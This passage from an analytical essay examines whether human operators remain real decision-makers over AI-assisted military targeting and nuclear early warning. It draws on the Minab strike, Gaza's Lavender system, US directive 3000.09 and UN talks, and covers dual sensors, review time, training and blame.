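AI's role in choosing the school is still unclear. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also that officials blamed human error rather than new technology. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Many of the details come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. NDTV, Hindustan Times and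 The New Indian Express all repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement is circular confirmation too.

For the substitution test, it matters less whether a person or a program put the school on the list. A reviewer who saw only an old classification and old pictures would probably have approved it either way.

### Decision support in nuclear warning

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that systems like these can displace human judgement while people keep formal authority. They compare nuclear warning, where time is inherently short, with Gaza, where they think commanders made it short.

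Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will recognise an attack faster and with fewer mistakes, which would give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this because officers would have to check the AI's conclusion, for three reasons:

- A good average record doesn't show that the system is right this time, and a rare false alarm could lead to nuclear war.
- AI can make strange mistakes that a person looking at the same data would not make.
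- Officers often can't see how the system reached its conclusion, so checking it takes longer.

Suppose AI reports an apparent attack four minutes sooner than officers do now, but the officers need six extra minutes to check the report. Leaders would then have two minutes less to decide than they do now.

Only extra checking time would reduce the gain, because officers already have to check alarms. If checking the AI took no longer than checking the present computers, leaders would gain the full four minutes. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements and claim only that checking may cancel the gain.

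Losing the data officers use to check a warning may be a greater danger. In June 1980, they could compare a false count with data directly from the sensors. If an AI system combined the satellite and radar data into one assessment and replaced those direct displays, an officer with ten more minutes could only reread that assessment.

In Gaza, the pressure on officers reportedly came from their superiors rather than from an incoming missile. Amoroso and colleagues rely on +972's reporting about Lavender and another system, the Gospel, which marks buildings. Sources told the magazine that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Amoroso and colleagues argue that this kind of pressure encourages automation bias and results in "a procedural façade of control". In their account, an officer may be blamed personally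 for wrongly overriding the system but can blame the AI after wrongly approving a target. The officer can also see the machine's list easily but has to work to find reasons against it.

The facts about Gaza are disputed, but they aren't the only evidence for the argument. In the Minab case, officials told the Los Angeles Times that an order for an overwhelming assault had cut the time for finalising targets. In both accounts, the pressure came from people who wanted more strikes, and the software made it possible to meet their demands. Commanders could have used the same software and given reviewers an hour for each target.

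### What nobody would otherwise have read

Supporters of these systems point to how much analysts missed without them. CSIS writes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) accepts that AI could lead to better-informed decisions but warns of significant risks.

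Minab supports this view too. If software had connected the 2019 note to the database entry, the reviewer would have had a reason to refuse the target. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

The note would not have counted as independent information, because it would have been part of the machine's output, and engineers could program a relay to reject any site with conflicting records. But it might have made the reviewer more of a decider by helping them use their own knowledge. For example, an analyst might see "new wall" in the note, look at the marks on the ground inside it, and recognise a playground. Together, the note and her experience could stop the strike even if neither would have alone.

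If the software later learned to recognise playgrounds, the same analyst would make better decisions but contribute less to them. AI can therefore improve a person's decisions without making that person more of a decider. The figures from Maxar and Cukor support the claim that decisions improve, but they don't show that the reviewer contributes more.

The benefit also depends on how the saved time is used. On Cukor's figures, an analyst who works on one file for ten hours spends 18 minutes analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend all ten hours on analysis. But if the analyst had to handle 33 files in those ten hours, each would again get about 18 minutes, and with more files each would get less.

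CSIS quotes an assessment that, in army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This roughly hundredfold increase in output per person suggests that each target now gets less human thought, though many of the 2,000 may have had other jobs. CSIS nevertheless claims that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but cites no test of this. For Gaza, RUSI concludes that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy.

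### How to tell the two effects apart

An exercise with known right answers could test both views. Analysts would receive a mix of genuine and false targets. For some of the false ones, the contradicting evidence would be in the raw data behind the summary, and for others it would exist only outside the system. Some analysts would use AI and some would not. Within each group, some would have a fixed time for each file, and the rest would have to work at the pace AI makes possible.

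If AI makes reviewers better deciders, those who use it should reject more false targets without rejecting more genuine ones, even at the faster pace. If Amoroso and colleagues are right, this advantage should shrink or reverse as the pace rises, until reviewers approve false targets almost as often as genuine ones. If the advantage appeared only when reviewers had plenty of time, that would suggest that the pace does more harm than the software.

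Organisers could also show different analysts the same file with one fact changed, such as a recent picture of a playground, and see whether the decision changes. This would come close to the substitution test.

Records from real operations would help, particularly if they showed how long reviewers had each file open, whether they looked at the original sources, and why they refused a target. The number of refusals alone would not show whether the refusals were informed or random.

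For nuclear warning, researchers could run simulated alarms with and without AI and measure the time from the first sensor signal to a verified assessment. They would also have to count mistakes, because officers could save time by checking less.

Neither the IDF's statements nor CSIS's account of Maven gives review times or rejection rates. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab could at least establish, for one strike, what was on the reviewer's screen and how long the reviewer looked at it.

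## What would keep the operator a decider, and is it worth the cost?

Designers and commanders control most of what an operator can see, who the operator can call, and what happens after the operator refuses. They can therefore make the operator more of a decider, but each way of doing so takes time or money, or means that some threats are missed.

### A second kind of sensor

American warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from a heat-sensing satellite, and the rising moon can cause one from a radar, but neither is likely to affect both.

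An alarm from the hypothetical warning system meant only a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose a radar network has the same error rates, but its faults are unrelated to the first system's. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 49.5 per cent. The officer who mistook a second screen of satellite data for a separate system reached the same figure, but it is correct here because the radar network is a separate system.

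Requiring both reports raises the share of missed attacks from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The delay is a bigger drawback. For the Soviet Union in 1983, waiting for the radars would have used up about half the warning time.

Much of the benefit disappears if the two systems share a fault. Suppose one false satellite alarm in a hundred has a cause that also produces a false radar report, such as test data in a computer that serves both. Two matching reports would then mean only about an 8 per cent chance of attack.

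If the operator only checks that two systems both report an attack, a relay could do the job. The second sensor makes a false alarm less likely, but it makes the operator a decider only if they see the two reports separately and can judge what a disagreement means.

### Raw data and a separate channel

Access to raw data lets a person catch a fault between the sensors and the summary, such as the faulty chip that produced false missile counts in June 1980. The main drawback is the extra staff time. If opening the original images adds ten minutes to each target file, 1,000 files a day would take 167 more hours of work, or 14 more people on 12-hour shifts who know how to read the images.

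Raw data can also mislead. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines a targeting system that identifies objects better than people do. During tests, staff wrongly distrust it whenever a real target is beside something that looks like a school bus. After the developers remove the distracting information, the staff agree with the machine more often and are right more often.

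Davidovic worries that developers keep adjusting a display until operators give the answer the developers consider correct, so the operators' agreement partly results from the design. Removing the bus from the display improves the test results, but it also removes what an operator would need if the object really were a bus. Developers could leave the full image one click away. This would let operators catch some mistakes, but some operators would also make the mistakes that the simpler display prevented.

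A channel that the machine does not feed can be as simple as a telephone line to another radar crew. Such a line addresses the problem on USS Gettysburg, where people elsewhere knew that the approaching aircraft were friendly. But someone has to staff the line, and a call takes time. If a ship first detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying towards it at 900 kilometres an hour, the crew has two minutes, and a 30-second call uses a quarter of that time. An enemy might also jam the line or imitate a friendly voice.

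### A way to report distrust

After studying the 1980 alarms, Podvig suggested adding a checklist option for distrusting the machine. An officer might have three choices: confirm the alarm, reject it, or mark the data as suspect. This last choice would alert every command post to the doubt and prompt the sensor crews to check. Crews could still take reversible precautions, such as starting engines, but nobody could launch a weapon because of that alarm until the check was complete.

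This would have let the Pentagon's duty officer on 3 June settle the matter without calling a more serious conference. In a real attack, though, the check would use up warning time. Officers might also choose "suspect" to avoid committing themselves, so the option needs a deadline, after which the alarm goes forward with the officer's doubt noted.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes a related measure for AI systems, in which operations would stop at mandatory human checkpoints when they reached set levels of escalation and the system would keep auditable decision logs. A checkpoint gives the operator time and authority, but an operator with no other source of information can only use the pause to reread the screen. The logs cost little and would help investigators tell an informed refusal from a random one.

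### Practising on wrong outputs

Crews who see only correct labels in training never practise rejecting a false one. Instructors can deliberately insert wrong outputs and record who notices. Patriot crews could have trained this way instead of through the rote drills that Hawley criticised.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe the aim as getting to know a system. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who notices small signs of what the animal is about to do. The operator may not understand how the software works but can learn to tell when it is near the limits of what it does well.

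Such training takes up exercise time, and it can make crews too suspicious. Suppose a system labels 1,000 tracks as hostile, but 10 of them are friendly aircraft. A crew trained on frequent errors holds fire on 8 of those 10, but also on 3 per cent of the 990 real attackers, or about 30. That is worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least nearly four times as bad as letting an attacker through.

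Instructors can't easily avoid the problem by making errors as rare in training as they are in service, because at one error in a hundred a crew would have to work through 1,000 labels to see ten mistakes. Instructors can make errors more common in training and tell the crew the true rate, though people may still remember the exercise better than the number. Teaching crews to make one more check when in doubt, rather than hold fire immediately, would also mean fewer missed attackers.

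### Protecting people who refuse

In Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025), the retired US Army officer Christopher Heatherly asks what happens to a leader who chooses an outcome the AI rates as less likely. He argues that if superiors don't support such leaders, the AI's percentages will determine the decision.

An officer can have a strong incentive to obey the machine even when nobody orders it. Suppose the officer expects a penalty nine times as large for refusing a genuine target as for approving a mistaken one. Refusing is then in the officer's own interest only if the chance of a mistake is above 90 per cent, although the officer's country might want a refusal at 10 per cent.

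Commanders can reduce this gap by announcing beforehand that they will judge a refusal on what the officer knew at the time, and then doing so. They will sometimes have to defend a reasonable refusal that let a real attacker through. Such a refusal may lead to deaths, and defending it is politically hard. They need not protect an officer who refused without looking at the evidence.

### What the American rules require

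The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. In June, US senator Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about any revision that limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

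The Pentagon directive's central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving ambiguities in the old directive unresolved. American diplomats have said in UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon but can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

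In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) notes that the directive covers approval of a weapon's development in much more detail than its use. The directive requires that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain the system. That is useful, but an explanation of the machine's output adds nothing to the operator's independent information. The clause on human judgement doesn't require the operator to have any information that the system lacks.

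A Senate committee has tried to define the clause more fully in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists requirements including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. A system could meet all of these requirements and still be its operator's only source of information. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill.

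The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could begin to record cases where operators correctly held fire. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

### Meaningful human control at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners and many governments want an agreement that requires meaningful human control. The United States prefers to speak of human judgement, and the United Kingdom uses "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

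The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. Recent drafts have combined the rival terms by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Deveraux writes that governments still disagree on what a commander must do before activating such a weapon and how much influence a person must have over it.

Meaningful human control comes closest of these formulas to requiring independent information. Article 36 objected that the person at the fire button had no other information. But most versions require only enough information and don't specify its source. A reviewer with a detailed file, plenty of time and the power to refuse could meet that standard even if everything in the file came from the machine.

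A stricter rule might require the operator to consult at least one source outside the system before attacking. The rule would be easy to write but hard to apply, because crews under missile attack may have no such source and reviewers could treat the consultation as a formality. These difficulties may be a reason to put the requirement in the procedures for particular weapons rather than in a treaty.

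### The nuclear commitment

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

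The American promise is a policy, so a later administration can change it without a vote in Congress. The Senate committee's draft would make part of it law by prohibiting AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023, and the new draft leaves out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

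The Senate draft is also narrower than the 2022 promise because it bans software only from making the decision to launch. The promise also covered actions that *inform* the president's decision, including judging whether a warning is real. A government could obey the ban and still let software assess the alarm, write the briefing and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. If everything the president knew came from that software, the president's own judgement might still matter, but nobody in the chain would have independently checked the facts.

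Even the broader promise sets no condition on what the human knows. A warning officer who forwarded every alarm would have satisfied it.

### Why not give the information to the machine?

If an operator's information is valuable, engineers could feed it directly into the machine. The earlier calculations support doing this for routine data. With balanced cut-offs, adding an independent source with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 to a machine with a sensitivity of 2 would reduce mistakes from about 16 per 100 to 13. Software can combine the two correctly every time, which Douer and Meyer's students could not do.

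Wood and Rebera reply that some human abilities cannot be written down as rules. One of their examples is the "naked soldier", a lawful enemy target who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine when someone has him in their sights. A targeting system may identify him correctly but miss the reason a person might hesitate. They add that people can notice important things they are not looking for.

Part of Wood and Rebera's argument is weak. They write that if these abilities could be codified, engineers could and probably would have coded them already, but engineers have yet to do many things that are possible. Modern AI systems also learn from examples and can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for. Wood and Rebera offer no test to show which human judgements AI will remain unable to make.

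The case for keeping the operator a decider is stronger when the information is unforeseen. Engineers have to choose in advance which sources to connect, and they won't connect one that nobody expected to matter. A cook on a warship might mention that he has just heard jets overhead, or a technician might remember leaving a test program running. A more capable AI could interpret either fact, but only if somebody thought to tell it.

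Some known sources are also worth keeping separate, because a fault in a computer that combines them all can corrupt everything at once. Direct sensor data gave officers a safeguard against this in June 1980. But a second, separate computer could also have compared those data with the false count, so this is a reason to have an independent check, and only sometimes a reason to have a human do it.

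### When decisions arrive too fast

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that human review will fail in high-intensity war. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, written for the college's journal War Room, compares operators to two women in a television comedy who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up again.

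If a system sends an officer 60 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes two minutes, the officer can review only 30 an hour. After four hours, 120 are waiting. The officer will reach the last of them four hours later, when the target may have moved.

Hill and Gerras expect officers to respond in ways that nobody planned:

- They may approve recommendations in bundles, which in practice moves them from in the loop to on the loop.
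- They may accept whatever the AI recommends.
- They may change the system's settings without permission, for example so that it handles more decisions itself or shows them less information.

This is a prediction, and the essay contains no measurements from the kind of war it describes. Its main real-world example is Lavender, the Israeli program whose reviewers described spending 20 seconds on each name. Those reviewers were choosing people to attack, and their superiors set the pace. The example shows that a large supply of targets can overwhelm a review, but it doesn't show that the review had to be so fast.

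Some of the queue comes from understaffing, and a second officer would let the team keep up with 60 recommendations an hour. Hill and Gerras reply that in the worst moments everyone will need help at once. That is plausible for a ship under attack, but less so for a headquarters choosing buildings to bomb, because a building like the school at Minab would still have been there an hour later.

Slowing down is risky even when the targets are fixed. An enemy may move missiles out of a warehouse, and any launcher can fire until it is struck. Commanders could quickly approve strikes on the few targets that are about to fire or move and require a full review of the rest.

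A team could also send people only the difficult cases. If 45 of the 60 recommendations concern fast objects over open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby, the system might handle those and leave 15 for the officer, who could review them in half an hour. But the system has to identify which cases are difficult. One that referred only low-rated alarms would not have referred the alarm Petrov received.

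Commanders can make other decisions in advance. Davidovic describes how they set up Aegis by choosing "doctrines", rules that give it more or less autonomy for different threats and places. A captain who knows when jets are due back could require human approval for anything on their route around that time. The captain's independent information would then affect the outcome even if nobody had time to use it once a track appeared.

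Wood and Rebera reach a similar conclusion by treating judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander who expects to be overwhelmed might let a system deal with incoming missiles and drones so that she can think about the rest of the battle. They advise her to look first for a more predictable system or a subordinate to take over the work.

### Judgement before launch

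Deveraux goes further and argues that people always control an autonomous weapon, because they design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. His framework would require trained and certified staff, clear authority to release the weapon, restrictions suited to the mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong.

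Davidovic also sees little moral difference between approving a single target and defining what a weapon may attack inside a box drawn on a map, if the information is equally good. She argues that if a system works better without a person confirming each target, requiring that confirmation is hard to justify on safety grounds.

They are right that the operator need not be the decider. A commander who knows refugees are in one valley and chooses another has changed the outcome as surely as someone who vetoes a shot. Keeping an extra person at a console does not improve on her decision if that person knows less than she did.

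But her information can go out of date after launch. Suppose she is certain that the box contains no civilians at launch, and there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that some will enter. After ten hours, the chance that civilians have entered is 18 per cent. A weapon that searches for that long therefore needs better sensors, a way to recall it, or someone who can learn that people have arrived. A shorter time limit is cheaper, but the weapon would miss targets that appear later.

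Deveraux's claim that a human is always in the loop applies to every weapon ever made, including landmines, which are among his historical examples. The soldier who buries a mine decides where it goes, but may know nothing about the child who walks there ten years later. We can't tell whether people controlled the mine well enough just from the fact that they controlled it.

If judgement moves to designers and commanders, officials should stop describing the operator as the safeguard. They would also have to change how they assign blame.

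### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public discussion treated those mistakes as the whole explanation and paid less attention to how automation had left the pilots with little practice for that situation.

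Military posts can have the same problem. Davidovic notes that supporters of human control value it partly because it identifies someone to hold responsible. If designers add a person for that reason but give them no other source of information, too little time, or no real power to refuse, they have created a moral crumple zone. The person makes the system look safer and gives investigators someone to blame, but doesn't prevent accidents.

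According to a Small Wars Journal (2026) summary of the 2026 presidential memorandum on AI, "commanders at every level remain personally accountable". That is fair when commanders choose the rules, the training and the pace of work, but less fair when a junior commander receives a faulty system and standing orders to trust it.

An actuator can still deserve blame, as when a sailor abandons the console or a reviewer skips a check that would have taken a minute. But punishing an actuator for a machine error that nobody in the post could have detected does not make the next error less likely, because the next person will see the same screen and have the same orders. Investigators would do better to ask who set those orders, who knew about the fault, and who decided how long a review could take.

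An officer who had the time and information to refuse a wrong target should not escape responsibility by blaming the AI. The crew of USS Vincennes misreported correct data, so it would have been false to defend them as a moral crumple zone, people blamed for a machine's failure.

Investigators therefore need to establish what the operator could have known and changed before they decide how much blame the operator deserves.
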